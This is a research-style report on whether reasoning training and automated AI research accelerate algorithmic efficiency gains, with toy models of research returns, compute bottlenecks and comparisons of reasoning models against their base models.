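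Some evidence supports this concern. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering helps at small amounts of compute but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. But good data could instead become more valuable as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues cite work showing that, with the right method of choosing examples, a model's error can fall faster than under an ordinary scaling law.

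Model improvements may also have a benefit that small experiments cannot measure. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long, and much research on architectures has gone into solving these problems. Such work may bring no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP and still be necessary for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP to work at all, so compute savings are a poor measure of its value.

Forecasts depend on whether past gains came from scale or from data. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before its essay even though training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. But most of the datasets in the September experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and selecting more carefully can bring only limited gains. Further progress would need new material from experts or other models, and the experiment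 tested neither.

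## The case that reasoning training could raise the pace

Reasoning training can supply some of that new material, because the model learns from whichever of its own solutions pass an automatic check. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The case that such training could raise the pace of efficiency gains combines four claims: the method is young and has many easy improvements left, it creates training signal that human text does not contain, smaller models can learn from the reasoning of larger ones, and models that reason better speed up AI research. Different researchers make these claims, and each needs its own evidence.

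### What each claim would have to show

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimate that reasoning training was worth roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training compute on some tests. They think the technique is so new that developers have yet to find many of the easy improvements, and in August 2025 they expected high returns for at least another year. The pace of efficiency gains would rise only if each version of reasoning training beat the last at the same compute, and by more than methods used to improve over the same time. Higher scores alone would not show this, because they can also come from more compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* repeats OpenAI's statement that o3 took ten times as much compute as the earlier o1, so o3's advantage probably came partly from scale.

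Human text mostly contains finished answers, and a model that imitates it has little to learn beyond what people have written down. With a verifiable reward as its training signal, a model can learn from solutions that nobody has written. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this can work above the human level because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. In self-play, the model also produces the problems or the opponents, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it mastered chess and Go. To show a gain in efficiency, researchers would have to compare a model trained this way with one that had the same compute and the best human-made data, and count the compute used in failed attempts.

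Distillation passes a strong model's reasoning on to other models. Epoch AI gives it as one likely reason the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to o1 within months. This is catch-up progress. To speed up the frontier, a model's worked solutions would have to help train a model better than itself. Forethought describes a way to do this, in which a model thinks for a very long time to produce better examples than any in its training data, and its successor learns from them. DeepSeek has already done something similar on a small scale. According to Ho and Berg, it partly distilled its V3 model from a reasoning model built on the older V2.5.

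The claim that reasoning training could speed up research is the most ambitious, because faster research would improve every kind of method, including pre-training. Its supporters need to show that models that reason better lead to more useful discoveries, not just more code or experiments, and that the extra discoveries outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ones.

### One large gain or a faster rate

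A one-time tenfold gain equals about 2.1 years of progress at 3× a year, as calculated earlier. A lasting increase in the rate looks smaller at first. The table compares the total efficiency gain under three assumptions, with the tenfold gain arriving at the start.

| Years | 3× a year | 3× a year and one tenfold gain | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 30× | 6× |
| 2 | 9× | 90× | 36× |
| 3 | 27× | 270× | 216× |
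| 4 | 81× | 810× | 1,296× |
| 5 | 243× | 2,430× | 7,776× |

The faster rate overtakes the single tenfold gain after about three years and four months. At three years the two totals differ by only a quarter, far less than existing studies disagree with one another. If the whole gain arrived at once, data from the early years would distinguish the two cases, but new methods usually spread and improve over time. If the gain arrived evenly over two years, efficiency would rise about 9.5× a year for those two years and 3× a year afterwards. Someone with data from only the first two years would measure 9.5× and could not tell that the rate was about to fall.

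An intermediate possibility is that the benefit of reasoning training keeps growing with compute. Epoch AI suggests that such training would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2 but becomes very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If this trend continues, the measured rate of efficiency gains could stay above 3× a year without any further invention, as it did for years after the transformer replaced the LSTM. That would last only as long as developers kept enlarging their training runs.

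A tenfold gain in effective compute equals only about ten months of overall progress at the recent growth rate, which Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, puts at about 15× a year. Redwood roughly estimates that such a gain would improve a model's ability by a little over one standard deviation among human professionals and allow somewhat faster and more numerous copies. This estimate is very uncertain and comes partly from comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams that people also take.

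Easy improvements to a young method run out, and distillation can only bring followers closer to the leader unless the leader also improves. Training signal that models generate themselves could have a lasting effect if a shortage of good data would otherwise slow progress. Of the four, only faster research could, in principle, keep raising the rate by itself.

### When research on AI speeds itself up

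Economists use a number r, the returns to research effort, to describe how efficiency responds to research. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. If r is 1, efficiency doubles too, and if r is 2, it quadruples. Because the total includes all past research, each doubling takes more work than the one before.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model to show why r matters so much. The model assumes that AI systems do all AI research and that the number of chips is fixed. At first the chips can run one system, which writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same chips can then run two systems, which together write two papers a month. Whether the next doubling takes more or less time than the first depends on how many papers it requires.

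| Doubling of efficiency | AI systems at work | If each doubling takes 3 times as many papers | If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

In the toy model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings come at equal intervals when r is exactly 1. If the number of papers triples with each doubling, r is 0.63 and progress slows down. If it grows by half, r is 1.71, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and an infinite number of doublings fit into eight months. In reality physical limits would end this, but nobody knows how far away they are.

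Progress can still be fast for a while if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where efficiency first doubles in one month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in under a year before progress slows further. If r is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

In the toy model, AI researchers become more numerous but never more capable, whereas reasoning training mainly makes them more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates the two effects. Better efficiency provides more AI research per unit of compute, while better capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. Because research needs all of its tasks done, even a very large number of AI systems may have to wait for people to do the tasks that AI can't. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software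 intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), add that nobody knows whether a researcher who is twice as intelligent is worth two ordinary ones or far more.

### How a higher measured rate raises r

Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research. If efficiency and effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' figure of 3× a year for efficiency. It also uses about 3× a year for effort, because staff at the leading companies has grown 2× to 3× a year and the supply of chips about 3.3×. This gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is the threshold.

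The answer therefore depends on the disputed rates of efficiency improvement. If efficiency improved 10× a year with the same growth in effort, r would be ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. Eth and Davidson argued for a higher figure. They thought a halving time of eight months was too slow because it left out post-training, so they took six months, or 4× a year, as a compromise between eight months and faster estimates from the cost of running models. They then allowed for r to be up to twice as high because of improvements that multiply with better training, such as fine-tuning, and plausibly twice as high again because of new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. Their best guess for r was about 1 to 4, before any correction for fixed hardware.

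Epoch AI agrees that moving from 3× to 10× a year should raise estimates of r, but says the increase should be several-fold, compared with about twofold in the simple ratio above. It also cautions that progress may have sped up only recently, with the rise of post-training. If that speed-up was a one-time gain, it would inflate estimates of r. For example, if efficiency improved 3× a year for three years and reasoning training added a single factor of ten, the total gain would be 270×, or an average of 6.5× a year. That would give an r of 1.7, even though the returns to ordinary research were still 1.

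Research effort is just as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers on language models, which gave a central estimate of r above 1. But this count misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that transformers borrowed from computer vision. They also used OpenAI's staff and compute, which leaves out academic research. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. Evidence from other software is also inconclusive. Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's central estimates of 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess.

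Even a known r would not settle whether today's models are good enough to start the loop. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1:

returns to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A tenfold efficiency gain adds about 15 points. With returns of 1, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate from engineers' reported productivity that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising.

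With returns of 2.1 instead of 1, the required figure would be only about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. But the rate can't be changed on its own. The statistical fits described earlier give a faster rate when compute is assumed to have less effect on capability, and a smaller effect weakens the loop. In the earlier illustration, going from 3.5× to 22× a year multiplies r by about 2.5, but the product of r and the effect of compute rises by only about 50 percent. Whether the loop passes the threshold therefore depends less on the efficiency estimate than it appears to, though the estimate could still put the loop on either side.

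### How fixed compute lowers r

These estimates attribute all the measured progress to research effort. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue that much of the gain since the LSTM appeared only because training runs grew. If they are right, the estimates give researchers too much credit, and more AI researchers on the same chips would not reproduce that part of the gain. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, although this figure is illustrative rather than measured. Halving the speed would halve r, which Forethought says could very plausibly prevent a self-sustaining acceleration.

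A separate problem is that research also needs compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Ho and Whitfill assume that effective research effort is proportional to L^(1/3) × K^(2/3), where L is the number of researchers and K is experiment compute. They chose the exponents by guessing that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If K is fixed, eight times as many researchers only double the effective effort, so r falls to a third. The table applies each correction separately to several published rates, with effort growing 3× a year.

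| Yearly efficiency gain | r with no correction | r if half the gain came from larger training runs | r with experiment compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 3× | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 6× | 1.63 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 10× | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| 60× | 3.73 | 1.86 | 1.24 |

With both corrections, even 60× a year gives an r of only 0.62. That rate is also the least suitable here because it measures catch-up progress, including distillation.

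The formula that Ho and Whitfill use may be too generous or too strict. It always allows more researchers to make up for a lack of compute, if inefficiently. If sustained progress needs growth in both, then effective effort eventually grows only as fast as experiment compute, and the loop stops whatever the value of r. Tom Davidson examines a formula of this kind in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*:

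F = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can do. With ρ = −0.2, K fixed and both weights set to one half for simplicity, an unlimited number of researchers can raise F by at most a factor of 2⁵, or 32, which is close to the cap of about 30 that Davidson gives. A thirtyfold increase in the pace of progress would still be enormous, but the pace could not keep rising beyond that.

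The data do not yet show which formula is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily researchers and compute can replace each other at AI companies. In their baseline model the two replaced each other easily, so compute would not be a hard limit. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the estimate fell to almost zero, meaning that extra researchers are of little use without extra compute. The models differ in whether they assume that progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest training runs, and whether it does is not clear from company spending records.

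Eth and Davidson offer several ways around the limit that compute places on experiments. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each one needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers may not need large experiments, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could find bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop them once the result is clear. Some work, such as improving prompts or the software around a model, needs few large runs.

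These replies are plausible for predicting how a known method will scale, but much less so for methods that seem useless until the model is large. Eth and Davidson acknowledge a related difficulty, which is that each past increase in compute let researchers look for good algorithms at a scale nobody had explored, and these easy discoveries would run out if hardware were fixed. They lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both outcomes.

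Training time could also slow the loop, since a large run takes months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can spend part of each efficiency gain on speed. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, developers can cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

Another limit is how well large numbers of automated researchers could work together. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that dividing the work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of them. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that as companies add more agents and compute to a problem, more of the work will be lost or repeated in practice, so progress will look more linear than exponential.

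In practice, compute would grow, because more capable models bring in money for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that this feedback can help overcome diminishing returns to research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to explosive growth within six years. But this growth requires new chips and factories, so the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning training would reduce the compute needed for a given model.

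In a note for METR (2026), two researchers who cowrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks compute limits will probably prevent an extreme acceleration, but he puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15 percent. No one in this debate has directly measured research progress with compute held fixed. Ho and Whitfill propose doing so by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

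### Will the data run out?

Past progress relied on fast-growing amounts of text, and Forethought accepts that data shortages already reduce the benefit of larger pre-training runs. But in a September 2026 essay, it argues that a lack of data will not stop AI research from accelerating once AI systems can do that research. It considers shortages of quantity, quality and coverage separately.

The amount of data matters least in this argument, because one can forecast faster efficiency gains without assuming that the dataset will keep growing. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments.

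Quality is a more serious problem because much recent improvement draws on human skill. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and the startup Mechanize turns real software into reinforcement learning tasks, in which a model may have to rebuild a program that human experts have already written. Once models surpass those experts, there is no better human work to copy. Developers would have to use compute to produce better examples and harder tasks, so improvement would become more expensive.

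Forethought replies that this slows progress but doesn't stop it from accelerating, because the difficulty is about equally large at every later stage. In the accelerating version of the toy model, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 3, 2.25 and 1.7 months, which still get shorter. This assumes the delay stays the same. If the delay grew by 40 percent with each doubling, because better work became harder to check, each doubling would take slightly longer than the last and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives no measurement that rules this out. It notes that data in many areas are already close to the level of top experts, and that the effect is probably small if progress there has not slowed.

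Coverage becomes a problem when AI systems invent new methods. Today's models are trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about the transformer, not just the paper that introduced it. A new design would have none of this material at first. Since models need far more examples than people do, they might be worse at research on their own inventions than on methods developed by people. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". Developers could reduce it by having models write a large and varied body of examples, or by finding ways for models to learn from fewer. Forethought would be surprised if all these data problems together more than doubled the time an acceleration takes.

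That reply concerns a period after AI systems match human researchers, and Forethought is less confident that they will reach that point. There is plenty of data on programming but little on judging which research to pursue, and skills from reinforcement learning still seem to transfer only weakly to other tasks. If that continues, developers may have to build training tasks for most parts of AI research one by one. This concession matters more for the next few years than the argument about later stages. It means verifiable rewards could supply plenty of training signal for some skills while progress in others still depends on people creating the data.

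### Gains where answers are easy to check

Reasoning training works best when a program can tell whether an answer is right. A program can compare a mathematics answer with a known solution or run tests on software, but it has no similar way to check whether a short story is good. Ho and Berg report that OpenAI found minimal improvement in personal writing and editing from the preview version of o1. Benchmarks may hide this weakness because they also tend to use closed questions with checkable answers. An efficiency estimate based on them could therefore show a sharp rise in pace that does not extend to other work. Ho and Berg expect the benefits to spread, citing OpenAI's attempts to train models on tasks that are hard to verify, but they still expect the largest gains in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

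A training method may work in a new subject even if a model it has already trained does not. Forethought notes that a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning method can master both games. Reinforcement learning could likewise spread from mathematics to other subjects. However, the rules of chess and Go provide an easy and reliable way to check who won, so the example does not show how to apply the method where experts disagree about what counts as a good answer.

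Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the wider abilities that matter to the economy. Models could speed up AI research even if they improved slowly at most other work, because much of that research is programming and optimisation, which computers can check. The compute needed for a fixed score in mathematics might then fall very quickly while the compute needed for good legal advice fell at the old rate.

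Even within AI research, some improvements are easier to check than others. A model can quickly test whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a new architecture works well in a large model takes an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with work such as making inference cheaper than with designing architectures, and they show how this could make efficiency rise quickly and then stall. Suppose two necessary processes each take half of the compute, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient reduces total compute to 55 percent, a gain of 1.8×. A hundredfold improvement raises the gain to only 1.98×, and it cannot exceed 2× unless the other process also improves.

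## Reasoning models compared with the models they were built from

The estimate that reasoning training was worth about ten times more pre-training compute comes from comparing pairs of models in which one is probably the other with reasoning training added. The difference in their scores measures the effect of that training only if the developer changed nothing else.

### From benchmark scores to a multiple of compute

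Ho and Berg started with OpenAI's GPT series, fitting a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to the models' pre-training compute and benchmark scores. They used the curve to estimate how much compute a non-reasoning model would need to match a reasoning model's score. They divided this estimate by the compute of the non-reasoning model in the pair to get the compute-equivalent gain.

The simplest sigmoid is a straight line if scores are converted to log-odds, so

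compute-equivalent gain = 10^(change in log-odds / s)

where s is the rise in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute. Suppose reasoning training raises a score from 50 to 75 percent, which adds 1.10 to the log-odds. The gain is 10× if s is 1.1, about 5× if s is 1.5 and about 24× if s is 0.8. These slopes are illustrative, but Mertens and colleagues' value for MMLU-Pro, 0.789, is close to the lowest of them.

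Ho and Berg got about 9× when they compared o1 at its high setting with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. They repeated the calculation with other versions of o1 and with o3, and on two mathematics benchmarks, Mock AIME and MATH level 5. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of around 10×, and were broadly similar to the ones for OpenAI's models.

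Ho and Berg think the reasoning models most likely took less than 20 percent more compute to train than their counterparts. If so, counting the extra compute would lower a tenfold gain to no less than about 8×. They suggest reasoning training was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. That fits the 7× gain Ho and colleagues credited to the transformer, but not the 352× gain Gundlach and colleagues estimated for large training runs.

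### Uncertain pairs and selected benchmarks

OpenAI has not said which model o3 was built from. Ho and Berg paired it with GPT-4o but say that GPT-4.1 is also very possible. For Claude, they assumed that 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, because Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic also improved the data or the base model, the gains attributed to reasoning training include the effects of those improvements.

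An opposite error makes the gain from reasoning look too small. The fitted curve attributes some of the benefit of better pre-training methods to compute, as do the regressions that pool models of different dates. In the example above, if the fit gave an s of 1.5 when the true value was 1.1, a tenfold gain would look like a fivefold one. Ho and Berg mention this risk but do not correct for it.

They could not check the result on many other model families because they had too few data points for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, no compute estimates for Google's Gemini models, and no clear reasoning model for Llama.

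The gain also varied between tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 64,000 tokens for thinking, gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks on Epoch AI's site with scores for suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. But a rise from 50 to 55 percent corresponds to a gain of only about 1.5× if s is 1.1, so widespread improvement does not imply a tenfold gain on every benchmark.

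Reasoning training brought little or no improvement on some tests, including GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photograph, and a creative-writing benchmark. This pattern depends only partly on whether a program can check the answers. On AidanBench, for example, which asks for varied answers to open-ended questions, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that probably took more compute to train. Benchmarks over-represent tasks with checkable answers, so reasoning training could still fail to help with much more than a tenth of ordinary work.

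### Better reasoning or longer reasoning

Reasoning models also write more before they answer. Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of this extra writing from that of training by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off. They credited training with the gain from 3.5 Sonnet to this version, and longer reasoning with the further gain from switching extended thinking on. The two contributions were roughly equal on a logarithmic scale, so a total gain of 10× would be about 3.2× from each.

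The split is not clean because, even without extended thinking, 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplies its output by a further 10 to 20. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), used the same data to adjust for this. He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and drew a line through them to find the score it would get if it wrote only as much as 3.5 Sonnet. Ord attributes the difference between that score and 3.5 Sonnet's to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

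| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest reasoning on MATH level 5 used about 30 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Ord acknowledges that a straight line cannot be right near 0 or 100 percent, which affects the Mock AIME result most. However, when he used a sigmoid instead, longer reasoning still accounted for the larger share of the improvement. If Anthropic also improved the base model, the true effect of reasoning training at equal length would be even smaller.

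Ord's shares are not directly comparable with Ho and Berg's even split, because he divides percentage points and they divide multiples of compute. His method also measures the benefit of training only for short answers, although he says the training taught the model to make good use of long ones. If 3.5 Sonnet had written 30 times as much without that training, it might have gained very little. In that case, most of the improvement required both the training and the longer answers, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide it between them. Ord's result is more useful for showing that developers pay for most of the improvement each time someone uses the model.

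### The exchange rate between training and inference

Before reasoning models existed, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) examined several techniques that save either training or inference compute by spending more of the other, in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* summarises their estimate as 10 to 100 times more inference compute in exchange for about 10 times less training compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* similarly says that a tenfold increase in inference compute is often worth a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training.

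At that rate, using 30 times as many tokens would be worth between 5 and 30 times more pre-training compute. Ho and Berg's tenfold gain is within this range, so reasoning models may have traded inference compute for training compute at much the same rate as earlier techniques. Reasoning training would still matter, because it lets a model take this trade further within a single answer. But a tenfold gain in training efficiency would not then mean a tenfold cut in the total compute needed to do a task.

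In a more recent example from MIRI, models with a given amount of training compute needed about 111,000 inference tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, while models with a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. The difference in inference compute is smaller because computation per token is proportional to model size, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* points out. If both groups were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the models with less training compute would have about a third as many parameters and need 4 to 5 times as much inference compute.

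Inference compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* describes a developer that starts with 10²⁶ FLOP each for training and inference and wants twice the output. It can double either amount, for a total of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP either way. But this substitution usually works over only a few orders of magnitude before returns diminish, so a very small model cannot match a very large one simply by reasoning for longer.

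### How use changes the total

The total compute for a model with N parameters and training compute C is

total = C + 2N × tokens per answer × number of answers

Suppose a developer can reach the same score in two ways. It can add reasoning training to a model with 100 billion parameters, which raises training compute by 20 percent and makes answers 30 times as long. Or it can pre-train a larger model that gives short answers, using ten times the original compute. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the original model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the larger one has about 316 billion parameters and takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a short answer is 500 tokens and a reasoned one is 15,000, the totals are as follows.

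| Answers over the model's lifetime | Reasoning model, total FLOP | Larger model, total FLOP | Which takes less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Reasoning model, by 6.9× |
| 1 billion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Reasoning model, by 2.8× |
| 3.9 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | About equal |
| 10 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Larger model, by 2.1× |
| 100 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | Larger model, by 6.9× |

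If the reasoned answers were only 10 times as long as the short ones, the break-even point would rise from about 4 billion answers to about 15 billion. Someone who runs a model a few thousand times on a hard scientific problem can ignore the inference cost, but a company with a popular chatbot cannot. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1 percent more to train than their base models, but that most of their headline results required about 30 times more inference compute. He adds that the leading companies were already spending more on running their models than on training them.

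The figures in the table apply only if every question gets a long answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that developers can answer easy questions quickly and use more computation on hard or valuable ones. If only a tenth of the questions in the example needed long reasoning, the average answer would be 3.9 times as long as a short one and the break-even point would rise to more than 140 billion answers. Larger models cannot adjust this way because their extra parameters add computation to every token.

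Counting inference also changes how developers should train the base model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes the compute needed to draw several answers to each question and the benefit of doing so, which the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues leaves out. It concludes that developers should then train on more text than the usual ratio of text to model size implies.

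### Whether the cost of longer reasoning lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but disputes that the resulting cost will last. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability has fallen by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 might cost $500 two years later. Costs fall because smaller models learn from larger ones, software and hardware improve, and developers train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

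The essay's example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million on a low reasoning setting. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

Most reductions in the cost of reasoning do not affect the comparison with a larger non-reasoning model. Cheaper chips, for example, reduce the cost of running both, whereas shorter reasoning reduces only the reasoning model's cost. In the worked example, reducing the 15,000 tokens by the same proportion as on FrontierMath would raise the break-even point to about 300 billion answers. Epoch AI also cautions that small models may reach a limit in what they can do, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models.

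The two sides also disagree about what more reinforcement learning would achieve. Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, that the charts contain few points, and that training methods have probably improved since.

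Inference costs can also rise because models are doing longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this should not count as inference scaling if the cost stays at the same fraction of what a person would charge. A model that does a task twice as long at twice the cost is no worse value than before. The essay suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, but the charts illustrating its argument use invented data. The argument concerns whether AI labour stays affordable, so inference compute still has to be counted when comparing two models on the same questions.

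### An experiment with matched models

Researchers can remove most of the uncertainty about the pairs by training both models themselves. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scale or Reason?*, using distillation rather than reinforcement learning. They trained two versions of base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Both versions learned from the same larger model's responses to the same prompts, but one saw only the answers while the other also saw the reasoning.

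At equal size, the reasoning version did better than the version trained on answers alone in 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 55.4, slightly above the 14-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone. But reasoning examples are 5 to 20 times as long, so training on them and generating them takes more compute. When Boizard and colleagues compared models at equal compute, training on answers alone was usually as good or better. Reasoning training did as well only on open-ended tasks in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

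Their measure of training compute covers only this final stage. On open-ended mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers roughly matched a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which took 1.6 times as much compute to fine-tune. But if both base models saw the same amount of text, pre-training the larger one took nearly five times as much compute, and pre-training uses far more compute than fine-tuning on about a million examples. The reasoning model was therefore probably more efficient in total training compute. The experiment is stronger evidence about the compute needed to run the models. On multiple-choice questions, reasoning made answers about 10 to 15 times as long, and most of the reasoning models were clearly less efficient to run.

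The choice of training examples also mattered. Models trained to reason only on mathematics problems scored lower on general open-ended tasks than models trained on the same problems without the reasoning. The gap was 23.6 points for the smallest model and 1.6 for the largest. An efficiency gain measured on mathematics could therefore come with worse performance on other tasks, at least in small models.

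### Newer models and older techniques

Nobody appears to have repeated Ho and Berg's calculation on the model pairs of 2026. Ord points out that people outside the leading companies can't easily do this, because differences between public models also reflect every other improvement made between releases. His second essay roughly compares later generations. On several benchmarks, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its scores, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5. By the exchange rate above, each step would be worth about 1.7 to 3 times more pre-training compute at a fixed length of reasoning, but the newer models may also gain from reasoning for longer.

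*The Reasoning Tax*, the closest study from 2026, examines only whether the gain in accuracy justifies the extra tokens, using 151 runs on seven benchmarks. Reasoning was more worthwhile on multi-step problems than on tests of recall or tests where models already score near the maximum. This agrees with Ho and Berg's finding that the benefit varies by task, but the study does not convert the benefit into training compute.

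Gains of this size predate 2024. Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gains from techniques that developers apply after pre-training. Most were above 5×, and many were above 20×. They based these estimates on scores from other researchers' papers, and many are lower bounds.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Inference compute |
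|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9× on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10× on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | No increase |
| Learning to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | No increase |
| Using a second model to choose among 100 solutions | Over 26× on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
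| Learning to follow instructions | Over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | No increase |

The last row shows how large the gain can look when a technique teaches exactly what the test measures. Ho and Berg note that reasoning training improved a wider range of benchmarks than most of these techniques. But the first row is very similar to their result, with a gain of about ten from about ten times more inference compute. Models such as GPT-4o already wrote out their steps, so the gain from reasoning training came on top of that earlier one. Davidson and colleagues did not know how far the gains from different techniques would combine, so the figures cannot be multiplied to give a yearly rate.

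Judging whether progress sped up also requires counting gains from earlier post-training techniques. If a tenfold gain from reasoning training is added to the estimated pre-training rate of about 3× a year, progress seems to accelerate in 2024, even if post-training had been supplying gains of similar size for several years.

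## Experiments on scaling reinforcement learning

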